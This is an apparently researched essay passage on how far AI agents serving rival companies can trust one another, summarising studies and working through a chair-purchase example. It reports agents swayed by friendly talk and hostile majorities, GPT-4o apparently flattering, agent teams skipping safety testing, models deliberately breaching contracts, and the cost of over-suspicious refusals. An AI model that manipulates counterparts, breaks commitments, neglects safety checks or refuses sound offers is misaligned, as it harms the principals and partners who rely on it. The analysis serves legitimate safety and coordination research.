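A company might simply ask its agent how much it trusts a seller. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, found that the answer can be misleading. They tried to build trust between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) through three rounds of friendly conversation, a prewritten friendly dialogue, or a system prompt describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust in three ways:

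- an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships
- investment games, in which one agent hands over money and hopes that the other will return a share
- persuasion, measured by whether the model changes its position when the other agent argues against it

The models' answers to the questionnaire were either barely correlated with their behaviour or strongly negatively correlated with it. After some small talk, GPT-4o said it trusted its partner much more, which Buyl and colleagues suspect is flattery, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Yet every way of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same.

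A prompt or a friendly chat can therefore change how an agent behaves without giving it any evidence about the other side. An agent's own report of its trust is a poor way for a company to detect this change. A sales agent could easily send three messages of pleasantries, and the purchasing agent might then accept an argument it would otherwise have rejected while still reporting that it was neutral.

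### Outnumbered by other agents

An agent may also ask other agents for advice. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that decides on a user's behalf after reading five opinions. From zero to five of these opinions came from adversaries that argued for a wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools, and each had one correct answer.

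Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five opinions were hostile. When all five were hostile, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Stronger models resisted a hostile minority better, but their accuracy fell more steeply once adversaries were the majority. A single adversary did more damage with a longer argument, and groups of adversaries did more damage when they ran on a more capable model. The six main models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, so newer models may fail at a different number of adversaries.

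Following a majority can be reasonable. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and three say yes while two say no. If all five are independent, "yes" has a 70% chance of being right. But if one party wrote all three "yes" answers, they should count as one opinion, and "no" has a 70% chance of being right. The five answers can be worded identically in both cases, so the agent has to know who wrote each one to choose correctly. Sybil attacks cause the same problem for reputation systems.

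Better reasoning may help less than one would hope. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly, but also become much more persuasive when they show their reasoning to others. A seller could therefore attach a long explanation to its offer, and the buyer would have no way to tell whether that reasoning produced the offer or was written to persuade. Ko and colleagues also tested a reasoning model as the decision-maker and found it similarly susceptible to a hostile group.

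### One agent that never gives way

A single agent can also dominate a group if the discussion lasts for several rounds. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. In simplified form, each agent ends up with a mixture:

final opinion = (1 − s) × own starting opinion + s × weighted average of the others' final opinions

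Here s is the agent's susceptibility to its peers, from 0 to 1. An attacker has s = 0 and never moves. Abedini and colleagues derive the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion, which depends on its position. Here are the results for a group of five in which agents that hear several others give the attacker a quarter of their attention:

| Attacker's position | Share if the others are very susceptible (s = 0.8) | Share if they are less so (s = 0.4) |
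|---|---|---|
| At the centre, relaying between the others | 84% | 52% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 60% | 31% |
| At the edge, heard only by the centre | 46% | 25% |

An equal share would be 20%. If the others gave their own starting opinions no weight, the attacker's share would be 100% in every position, however little weight they gave the attacker. The top row shows a risk for marketplaces, because an agent that relays everyone's messages has the most influence even if nobody thinks highly of it.

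The model closely matched the behavior of groups of language-model agents in the paper's experiments. Making every agent more stubborn protects the group but makes agreement harder, so Abedini and colleagues instead reduce the weight given to suspected attackers as the discussion goes on. This reduced manipulation in their tests. Using it in practice requires distinguishing attackers from honest agents that refuse to change position because they are right.

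An agent's influence on other agents is a poor guide to its accuracy. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models, none of them an attacker, that debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when explaining why it had changed its own verdict.

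### When each agent leaves the checking to another

Agents can also trust too much when no one is trying to persuade them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

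With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task therefore did not predict a good result on the other.

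Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and, if they noticed harm, less likely to fix it. Across all models, the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours. It had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap much less well.

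The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

The same lapse could occur in the chair purchase. The purchasing agent may assume that the marketplace has checked the seller's stock, while the marketplace assumes that buyers ask for proof. The remedy is harder to apply here because the buyer and the wholesaler are unlikely to let one agent change both their systems. They could agree on a written specification, but a specification alone improved the sepsis results by only 15 points and helped inconsistently across models.

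### Several agents, but seldom several principals

None of these experiments involved real principals with money at stake. They also differ in whom the agents were supposed to serve:

| Study | Whom the agents serve | What would differ between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Qi and colleagues | Mostly one organisation, though one scenario has a manager and a client | A company would rarely order its agent to trust a competitor fully |
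| Buyl and colleagues | Nobody in particular | The other agent may run on another model and profit from being believed |
| Ko and colleagues | One user, whose agent hears helpful and hostile advisers | Most advisers would be neither, because they have interests of their own |
| Abedini and colleagues | In the theory, self-interested agents with no common principal | Refusing to move on price is normal bargaining |
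| Srinivasan and colleagues | One principal with one shared task | Nobody could order the whole team to accept a safety lead |

*Worse Together* came closer to a multi-principal system by giving each simulated user a separate agent, but it measured coordination more than judgement about whom to believe.

An individual model's weaknesses carry over best to settings where the parties' interests conflict. If friendly words or repeated claims sway an agent when nothing is at stake, a counterparty with something to gain can use them. The exact rates at which agents are swayed carry over much less well. A purchasing agent that expects sellers to exaggerate might be more careful than an adviser in a friendly team, or it might be easier to mislead because only the seller knows the stock figures.

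### Scoring a message by the reader's attention

One proposed remedy is to score each message before the agent acts on it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines six dimensions of trustworthiness: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, absence of bias, clarity, and quality of language. Its method, A-Trust, estimates these from a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight the model gives each earlier piece of text.

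A language model divides its attention among many parallel units called heads. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. A-Trust measures each head's attention to the message and averages this over the layers, which gives 32 numbers per message. Six simple statistical models then turn these numbers into six probabilities, one for each kind of flaw. He et al. trained these models on more than 20,000 messages, in which each flawed message had exactly one kind of flaw.

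A-Trust's scores separated flawed from sound messages more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did. He et al. conclude that a model's attention can reveal flaws that its stated rating misses. However, the comparison favours A-Trust because the researchers trained it, but not GPT-4o, on examples from the same collection as the test messages. They also used GPT-4o to write the examples for four of the six dimensions, so A-Trust may partly be recognising how GPT-4o writes deliberately bad messages.

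A-Trust uses attention from a model that reads the message, so the buyer can screen the wholesaler's messages even if the wholesaler's model is closed. If the buyer's own agent also runs on a closed model, the buyer can screen them with a separate open model.

The larger difficulty is that the message alone doesn't show whether it is true. "We have 40 chairs in stock" is clear, relevant and grammatical whether the warehouse holds 40 chairs or none. The training examples for factual accuracy came from FEVER, a set of claims that people can check against Wikipedia, which doesn't list the wholesaler's stock. The examples for bias came from a collection of social stereotypes, so they are little help in judging a seller who exaggerates how fast the chairs are selling.

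Screening can also reject honest messages. The system blocks a message if any of its six scores is too high. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of sound messages and these errors were independent, the six tests would block about 26% of them. A reliable supplier that writes awkward English might lose orders because of its grammar. The system also records each sender's violations and can restrict repeat offenders, so the supplier's later messages could be affected too.

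### Combining scores and tying permissions to them

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose using trust scores to decide what an agent may do. They keep five scores for each agent. These cover the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, whether it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score resembles a beta reputation score, except that a failure weighs more than a success. If an agent passes a share r of its checks and each failure counts w times as much, its score settles at

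r / (r + w(1 − r))

With w = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13.

A generalised mean combines the scores. For n scores T₁ to Tₙ with equal weights, it is

combined score = ((T₁ᵖ + T₂ᵖ + … + Tₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much a high score can compensate for a low one. Suppose a sales agent scores 0.9 for behaviour, 0.9 for keeping to its role and 0.2 for the reliability of its claims:

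| Rule | p | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.2) | 0.42 |
| Setting in the paper's simulation | −6 | the formula above | 0.24 |
| Weakest link | towards −∞ | the lowest score | 0.20 |

If a permission requires a score of 0.55, the agent would get it under the arithmetic mean but not under the other three rules. Politeness could therefore earn the permission for an agent that makes false claims under the arithmetic mean, but would hardly help it under the others. Choosing p requires a judgement about what the scores are for. A low score for reliability should probably block a large order, but the same rule would also block an accurate agent that scored badly on something irrelevant to the task. The combined score isn't a probability, so 0.42 doesn't mean that the agent will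 deliver 42% of the time.

Nipu and colleagues also let a low score reduce the scores that depend on it:

adjusted score = score × (1 − c × (1 − score it depends on))

The constant c ranges from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (full dependence). With c = 1, a behaviour score of 0.9 and a reliability score of 0.2 give an adjusted behaviour score of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The controller recalculates the scores at each step and withdraws a permission once either the combined score or a required individual score is too low. Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent whose claims become unreliable loses its high-risk permissions, however well it behaves.

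The proof assumes that every score comes from an informative check, but the paper does not test this assumption. Its evidence comes from simulating one agent without a language model, using random numbers to represent passed and failed checks. In 20,000 random draws, the combined score never left its proven limits, which confirms the algebra. In another test, the agent's claims suddenly became unreliable while its behaviour stayed good, and the controller withdrew the permission after a median of two steps.

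That speed may be partly due to a narrow margin for honest agents. An agent that passes 90% of all its checks has a score of 0.75 on all five measures. If the four measures other than reliability depend fully on it, their scores fall to 0.56, and the combined score at p = −6 is 0.58, barely above the simulation's threshold of 0.55. An honest agent could then lose its permission through a little bad luck. The paper does not report how often the agent lost permission before it became unreliable.

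In the chair purchase, the reliability check would also be slow, because the buyer can confirm a stock figure only on delivery. Two steps might therefore mean two failed orders. Limiting the sales agent's permissions doesn't stop the purchasing agent from believing a false figure.

### Counting wrong refusals

An agent can avoid every deception by refusing every offer, so a test that counts only deceptions rewards excessive suspicion. In the burning warehouse, the strict form of the over-exposure measure records a failure if the manager reveals the code and a success if the manager refuses, even though the gold is then lost. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* measures how often a team leader rejects a misleading adviser's wrong answer. A leader that ignored all advice could do very well on that measure. In the study by Ko and colleagues, five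 honest advisers improved accuracy only slightly or not at all, so a leader could have ignored them with little loss of accuracy. A buyer can't ignore the seller in the same way, because the seller has information the buyer needs.

A measure of well-placed trust has to count both errors and what they cost. Suppose two purchasing agents each receive 100 offers, of which 10 are false. A refused genuine offer costs the buyer $300 in lost savings, and an accepted false one costs either $2,000 or $8,000:

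| | Credulous agent | Suspicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| False offers accepted, out of 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Genuine offers refused, out of 90 | 5 | 50 |
| Total loss if each false offer costs $2,000 | $11,500 | $17,000 |
| Total loss if each false offer costs $8,000 | $41,500 | $23,000 |

The suspicious agent looks five times better than the credulous one if only accepted falsehoods are counted, but it is the worse choice when each of these costs $2,000. When setting the thresholds for A-Trust, He and colleagues count both accepted falsehoods and rejected good messages. Their rule amounts to maximising the share of bad messages blocked minus the share of good messages blocked. The credulous agent scores 50% − 6% = 44% and the suspicious one 90% − 56% = 34%, so the credulous agent ranks higher in both cases, whatever the errors cost.

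In a laboratory, researchers know which claims are true, so they can count how often a model accepts a false claim and how often it rejects a true one. The experiments with signed approvals used matched true and false claims, and a trusted sender made models more willing to act on both. In a real market, a buyer never learns whether a seller it turned away would have delivered. It could test this by accepting a few small offers that its agent would normally refuse, but, as with ratings, small orders are weak evidence about large ones.

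Even accurate error rates would soon become outdated, because sellers respond to them. If sellers learned that a purchasing agent accepted half of all false offers, more than ten in every hundred offers it received would soon be false.

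## Can agreements and platforms replace trust between rival principals?

The buyer can avoid some of these judgements by changing the deal. If the marketplace holds the buyer's money and pays the wholesaler only after 40 chairs arrive, a false stock figure can still cause a delay, but the wholesaler can't get paid without delivering. The purchasing agent then doesn't need to judge the sales agent's honesty on that point, although both companies now depend on the marketplace. Protocols, formal contracts and deposits also limit what either side can gain by misbehaving.

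### Announcing plans before acting

MPAC, the coordination protocol from Qian and colleagues, applies this idea to shared resources such as a code repository. A session works as follows:

1. Each agent joins and asks for certain roles. A coordinator program grants only the roles that the session's policy allows, so an agent cannot appoint itself arbiter.
2. Each agent announces what it plans to do, which resources it will touch and how urgent the work is.
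3. The coordinator compares the lists of resources. If two plans overlap, it sends the agents a conflict report with the type and severity of the conflict.
4. Each agent accepts or disputes the report, and can escalate an unresolved conflict to an arbiter.
5. Someone with the necessary role issues a binding decision. If nobody does so in time, the coordinator freezes the contested resources and rejects further changes to them.
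6. An agent that changes a resource submits hashes of the old and new versions. If another agent has changed the resource in the meantime, the coordinator rejects the change and the agent has to redo it.

In a demonstration with Alice's and Bob's agents, the coordinator noticed that their plans overlapped. Alice's agent argued that its security fix should go first, and Bob's agent agreed. Bob's agent then submitted changes based on the old files, had them rejected, and redid its work on top of Alice's. Both agents ran on Claude, so their quick agreement is weak evidence of how agents with opposing interests would behave.

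Qian and colleagues see three ways to settle a conflict when nobody has authority over both sides: the principals agree, apply an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or turn to an arbiter both accept. MPAC can check that a decision comes from the right arbiter, but the parties have to choose that arbiter themselves. If both rivals have the owner role, which lets them settle conflicts before escalation, their policy also has to stop either one from ruling in its own favour. Freezing the resources prevents a hasty change but helps whichever side benefits from delay.

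The main benchmark measured how quickly three Claude agents reviewed a code change that affected three modules, once in sequence with human mediation and once in parallel under MPAC. Total time fell from 132 to 27 seconds, and the time agents spent waiting or redoing work fell from 69 to 3 seconds. This was a single run, and much of the gain may come from working in parallel. The sequential run used 63 seconds of model time, which would take about 21 seconds if split evenly among three agents working simultaneously. A fairer baseline would let the agents work in parallel without announcing their plans and then repair the conflicts.

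Qian and colleagues also wrote 66 tests that try to get around the rules, for example by omitting a field to evade a freeze. These tests assume an honest coordinator, and the researchers leave a rigorous treatment of lying participants to future work. An agent could lie by leaving a file off its announced list. MPAC can also run in a mode where agents need approval before each change, which Qian and colleagues recommend for work between organisations. But the agent still makes the change itself, so the approval requirement is enforced only if the repository refuses unapproved changes.

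Researchers disagree about how far existing protocols cover this. Qian and colleagues describe Google's A2A as designed for a single principal who delegates work. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A and describes it as supporting agents of competing principals. Both accounts may be partly right, since rivals can exchange offers through A2A even though it has no rule for deciding between them.

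### From a user's wishes to a shared protocol

ARIA has nearly £50 million for *Scaling Trust*, its programme to develop agents that can work out such rules for themselves. Its programme thesis divides the job into four components, which might handle the chair purchase like this:

| Component | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | A security policy from the user's vague wishes | The buyer's agent may not reveal the $8,000 ceiling or pay before inspection |
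| Negotiation | One shared policy from the two sides' policies | The buyer deposits the money before shipping, and the wholesaler gets it after inspection |
| Security reasoner | A protocol that enforces the shared policy | An escrow account with a fixed inspection period |
| Report | A short statement that the user can check | Proof that the agent kept to the ceiling and the payment rule |

The security reasoner might choose from a list of approved protocols or, in ARIA's more ambitious version, invent new ones. For example, the two agents could compute on encrypted data to find out whether the buyer's ceiling is above the wholesaler's lowest price without revealing either figure. But each side could still enter a false figure to get a better price, just as Alice and Bob could exaggerate their preferences.

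ARIA is especially interested in credible commitments, in which an agent verifiably binds itself to a future action. One of its examples is a lender that reads a customer's financial history, makes a decision and then proves that it has deleted the data. An agent running on secure hardware might be able to prove that it erased its memory, whereas a human loan officer can't prove that they have forgotten something. The proof would cover only the copies under the hardware's control, so the protocol would also have to stop the agent from sending the data elsewhere before erasing it.

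### Can coordination come before alignment?

ARIA believes that researchers can work on coordination separately from alignment, which it defines as keeping agents consistent with their users' preferences. It expects to make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". This is plausible for limits that someone can state exactly and enforce outside the agent. For example, an escrow account protects the buyer from a dishonest sales agent whether that agent is misaligned or faithfully serving a dishonest wholesaler.

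The best evidence for ARIA's view comes from agents that roughly followed their instructions. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) simulated an 11-week catering contract in which the customer made payments, the supplier bought ingredients and delivered meals, and nobody enforced the contract. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol played either role, with instructions to maximise their own payoff. Each model's partner was a program that kept the contract unless the model broke it first.

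As suppliers, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games, compared with 3% for a program designed to comply. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the meals had arrived. Easier contracts did not lead to fewer breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

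These agents served their own principals' short-term interests, so aligning them more closely with those principals would not necessarily protect the other side. Breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, when the prompt told the models not to break the contract first or said that they would deal with the same partner again. But the models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned substantially less than the compliant program. A company whose rivals cheat may therefore hesitate to give its agent such a prompt.

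Coordination tools still depend on an aligned agent to turn its user's wishes into a policy. If the office manager asks for chairs that are comfortable all day and the agent writes "40 chairs, under $8,000", the protocol will enforce the order even if the chairs are uncomfortable. The negotiating agent must also know which terms its principal would give up. In the negotiations that Sajja and colleagues ran, 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal, and enforcing those contracts would have made the losses more certain.

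ARIA acknowledges some of these difficulties, asking how to avoid misstating users' goals and warning that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people. Its separation therefore works for dividing up the research, but a secure protocol between misaligned agents could still serve neither user.

### Would either side follow the protocol?

A protocol needs less enforcement if both sides gain by following it. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language from the research organisation Basis that lets agents check whether they would both gain from following a protocol before they agree to it. The language builds on choreographic programming, in which one program describes a whole exchange and a compiler divides it into a separate program for each party. Every message one party sends has a matching step in which the other receives it, so the two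 can't get stuck waiting for each other.

Pact marks the points in such a program where a party makes a choice, such as the seller's price and the buyer's decision to accept. It also lists what each party values, such as the quality of the goods, and marks facts that neither party chooses during the exchange, such as whether this batch is well made. These additions turn the exchange into a formal game, and each agent can add its own beliefs and calculate how to play.

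Gopinathan and colleagues demonstrate this with a bookseller who knows a book's quality and a buyer who sees only its price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charges a high price for bad books too. A buyer who anticipates this gives the price less weight. This resembles George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers' uncertainty about quality affects the whole market. The purchasing agent could use the same analysis to recognize that price alone is weak evidence of the chairs' quality, and ask for inspection before payment.

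The result depends on what each side believes about the other. A Pact program records what a party values but not how much, because the designers expect parties to lie about the amounts. The buyer might assume that the wholesaler wants repeat orders and conclude that the deal is safe, when the wholesaler is about to close. Pact analyses incentives but does not enforce anything by itself. Gopinathan and colleagues call their work preliminary and have not yet proved that the translation from programs into games is correct.

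### Stakes and escrow

If cheating would otherwise pay, the parties can change the incentives by each putting down a stake. For a party that cares only about its expected profit, a stake deters cheating if

chance of detection × stake > gain from cheating

Suppose a supplier can gain £5,000 by cheating and has a 25% chance of being caught. If it keeps the £5,000 even when caught, the stake must exceed £5,000 / 0.25 = £20,000 to deter cheating. If it has to pay the £5,000 back, a stake above £15,000 is enough.

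"Detection" here means that the supplier loses its stake, so someone must be able to establish the breach as well as notice it. The judge may also punish an honest supplier by mistake. Only the difference between the two probabilities then deters cheating:

(chance that a cheat loses the stake − chance that an honest party loses it) × stake > gain from cheating

For a gain of £5,000, the stake has to exceed these amounts:

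| Chance that a cheat loses the stake | If honest suppliers never lose it | If honest suppliers lose it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £10,000 | £11,111 |
| 25% | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| 10% | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| 5% | £100,000 | No stake is enough |

In the second row, an honest supplier with a £25,000 stake would lose £1,250 per deal on average and would have to raise its prices to cover the loss. Large stakes also exclude small firms, since a supplier with ten such deals open at once would have £250,000 locked up.

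Escrow holds the payment instead of an extra deposit. It would prevent the most common breach by GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, because the customer would no longer hold the last payment. But someone must decide when to release the money. If the customer has to confirm delivery, it can demand a discount before confirming. If the money goes to the wholesaler automatically after three days, the customer has no protection against defects that appear later.

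The stake has to come from a principal, because an agent has nothing to lose. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that programs typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so punishing the agent has no effect. In *PACT*, an internet draft unrelated to Basis's language, Sharma (2026) argues that existing specifications let agents prove their identity and move money but don't make anyone financially liable if a result never arrives. The draft would require every agent contract to include liability terms signed by both parties, and would extend liability to subcontractors. The wholesaler would then be liable to the buyer for a late delivery, and the carrier to the wholesaler. Sharma leaves open which body would hear a dispute about whether the delivery was late.

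### Who judges a breach?

Rival principals can use a program to enforce their agreement. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an ARIA-funded project in which agents negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Marro argues that neither side can undermine such a contract. This is a strong guarantee for digital payments, but in a sale of chairs, the program can't check whether the chairs arrived or whether their armrests wobble. The payment then depends on someone's report.

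A person or a language model has to interpret a contract written in plain language. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared plain-language contracts with contracts in code. Two agents had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One agent started with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither could finish without the other's help. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they could break these promises.

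For the code contracts, a separate language model turned the agents' negotiated terms into a list of squares that each would pay for. Both agents had to approve the list, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. For the plain-language contracts, the separate model reread the negotiation on every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each agent needed the other, the results were:

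| Type of agreement | Games in which both agents finished |
|---|---|
| Code contract | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Plain-language contract | 46% |

Plain-language contracts did worse than no contract. Contracts usually covered too few squares for the agents to finish, so they still had to trade. With plain-language contracts they proposed only half as many extra trades, apparently because they thought the contract was enough. Bad judging doesn't seem to be the reason, since the judge was highly accurate and both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. The six models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4.1, and each played against a copy of itself. Agents from rival companies might disagree more often about what a sentence meant.

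Both kinds of contract relied on a language model to interpret the negotiation. The agents saw the code contract's interpretation before the game started and could reject it, whereas under the plain-language contract the judge interpreted each move during play. A company that can't avoid plain language could get part of this advantage by asking the judge to rule on likely disputes before signing. If the judge says that 38 chairs out of 40 would count as a breach, the wholesaler can still ask for a different clause.

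Rivals also have to agree on the judge. In one MPAC demonstration, a Claude agent instructed to act as judge settled a dispute between two other Claude agents. A buyer whose agent runs on another company's model might object, since the judge could share the other side's reading of the contract. Both sides would also write their arguments to persuade the judge, and language models can be easy to persuade. The parties could allow an appeal to a person, but this would cost too much for purchases worth a few cents.

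### A platform in the middle, or none

A marketplace can offer common rules, an escrow account and a judge in one place. It can also give principals a cooling-off period to cancel deals their agents made by mistake. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments, many of the necessary controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action, which no company can provide alone.

Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture* compares agents of competing companies to the clerks of 31 London banks who met every afternoon in 1832 to settle accounts. Each bank already kept good records, but the banks needed a common system for dealing with competitors they did not trust. Salesforce sells software for running agents, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. The comparison also suits payments better than purchases, because banks can settle a debt by comparing two sets of figures,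 while whoever judges the chair purchase may have to inspect the chairs.

ARIA argues against relying on platforms because a platform that connects two agents controls their identities, the rules and the fees, and may be able to see everything they do. ARIA wants shared security protocols that let agents find each other, negotiate and verify commitments directly, with privacy "guaranteed by architecture, not a platform's promise". Marro adds that agents can negotiate in seconds what might take people months, which would make separate agreements practical for many more deals.

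Decentralised infrastructure removes the need for a single operator but still requires trust in other parties:

| What the parties need | Whom they trust on a platform | Whom they trust without one |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who the other side is | The operator's registration checks | The issuers of credentials |
| Stable, fair rules | The operator, which may favour large customers | The authors of the protocol and anyone who can change it |
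| Safe custody of money | The operator's honesty and solvency | The smart contract's code and the blockchain |
| Correct facts about delivery | The operator's dispute staff | Whoever reports the delivery to the contract |
| A remedy for mistakes | The operator's power to reverse a deal | An arbiter or delay that the parties included in advance |

Smart contracts and platforms overlap more than their supporters suggest. A smart contract can provide a cooling-off period by holding the money for three days, and it can name an arbiter for disputes. A platform can use cryptography to keep its operator from reading the offers. The two still differ most clearly in who can deal with a situation that nobody foresaw. A platform's operator can usually reverse an absurd result, but it can use the same power to favour one side. Without such an operator, the parties may have to accept the result of an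 error in the code.

For the chair purchase, a marketplace seems the better choice if both companies already accept it, because disputes about furniture need a human judge and $8,000 is too little to justify a custom protocol. This changes if one company suspects the operator of favoring the other, because the companies then disagree about which party's failure the system must withstand. ARIA plans to test secure coordination in open competitions from early 2027.

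### Terms that both sides read in the same way

Neither a platform nor a protocol ensures that the two sides have agreed to the same thing. A fixed format can settle how to read a date such as 03-07, but it is harder to write one for "comfortable chairs in good condition". The wholesaler's agent may take this to mean new chairs without visible damage, while the buyer's agent may also expect adjustable backs. Each agent can then honestly report to its principal that the terms are settled.

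The agents could replace vague words with measurements, such as a seat height between 42 and 52 centimetres. This makes a breach easier to prove but encourages the wholesaler to meet the numbers with chairs that are uncomfortable in other ways. More detail also doesn't guarantee a better contract. The agents that Sajja and colleagues tested left out clauses for foreseeable problems, such as what happens after a short delivery. Prompting them to add such clauses made the contracts barely more complete or easier to fulfil.

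The two agents could also compare their readings of the contract before signing. Each could judge whether, for example, 50 imagined deliveries met its terms, and they could then discuss any cases where they differed. If all 50 answers matched, they could be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than about 6% of similar cases. But the real dispute might involve something the examples didn't cover, and a wholesaler could give generous answers before the sale and strict ones afterwards unless the answers became part of the contract. Two agents running on the same model might also agree on a reading that neither company intended.

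Even when both sides interpret an agreement the same way, it is hard to enforce if nobody can verify the outcome. Suppose they agree that "comfortable" means staff can work a full day without back pain. Staff can have pain in good chairs or none in bad ones, so a careful wholesaler might lose its stake to complaints in 20% of deals and a careless one in 30%. Deterring a wholesaler from sending worse chairs to gain £5,000 would then take a stake of more than £50,000, and a careful wholesaler would lose over £10,000 per deal on average. That is more than the chairs cost, so no honest wholesaler would accept the contract.

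## How can trust assumptions be tested, and failures traced, across organisations?

Testing before a sale is more valuable when the outcome is this hard to judge afterwards. The buyer can test its purchasing agent as often as it likes, but the purchase also depends on the sales agent and the marketplace, which belong to other companies.

### Why nobody can test the whole system

Engineers normally test a system by running all of it, changing one part and running it again. The buyer can't do this because it has no copy of the sales agent and can't tell when the wholesaler changes that agent. The wholesaler has the same problem with the purchasing agent, and the marketplace has it with both agents.

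Testing each agent separately would miss failures that arise between them. Suppose the purchasing agent raises its offer by 2% whenever a seller mentions another interested buyer, and the sales agent mentions one whenever an offer rises. Each habit may look harmless in tests run by that agent's owner. Together, they push a $7,000 offer to $7,883 in six rounds, and only the $8,000 ceiling prevents a seventh increase. The failure depends on the agents having opposed goals, since a sales agent that worked for the buyer's own company would gain nothing by inventing a rival buyer. Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation's controls can address failures of this kind.

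### Simulated counterparties and joint tests

The buyer can write its own sales agents and let the purchasing agent negotiate with them. It then knows which claims are false, can run thousands of negotiations, and can try attacks that no real seller would agree to demonstrate. This gives it a failure rate for each type of seller, but its overall risk also depends on how common each type is:

risk = sum over all types of (share of sellers of that type × failure rate against that type)

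Suppose the purchasing agent makes a bad purchase in 1% of deals with honest sellers, 30% of deals with sellers who exaggerate and 60% of deals with sellers who plant instructions in their listings. If these types make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the market, the overall risk is 4.2%. If they make up 70%, 25% and 5%, it is 11.2%. Simulations can estimate the failure rate for each type of seller but not each type's share of the market, which changes as sellers learn what works. The simulated sellers also use only tricks that the buyer thought of or its chosen model generated.

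In a joint test, both companies bring their real agents into an isolated environment and trade with play money. This can reveal problems that neither side thought to simulate, such as two agents that read 03-07 as different dates or make the same mistake at the same time. But the wholesaler could send a better-behaved version of its agent, and the buyer would show a future opponent how it bargains. Joint tests also don't scale well. A marketplace with 300 buyers and 200 sellers has 60,000 pairs of agents, and one update to one sales agent makes 300 test results out of date.

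Joint tests therefore suit a few important partners, while simulations suit rare attacks. Companies can also combine the two by simulating a new seller for each unexpected behaviour found in a joint test.

### Where such tests could take place

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a philanthropic funder's call for research proposals, identifies the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as a major bottleneck. It asks for environments with many agents that behave like the most advanced ones, and for a principled account of when to trust conclusions from simulations. Running thousands of advanced agents is expensive, so one suggestion in the call is to use smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Results from these smaller models could be especially misleading about trust, because in the tests described earlier, teams broke their limits far more often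 when a cheaper model did the delegated work.

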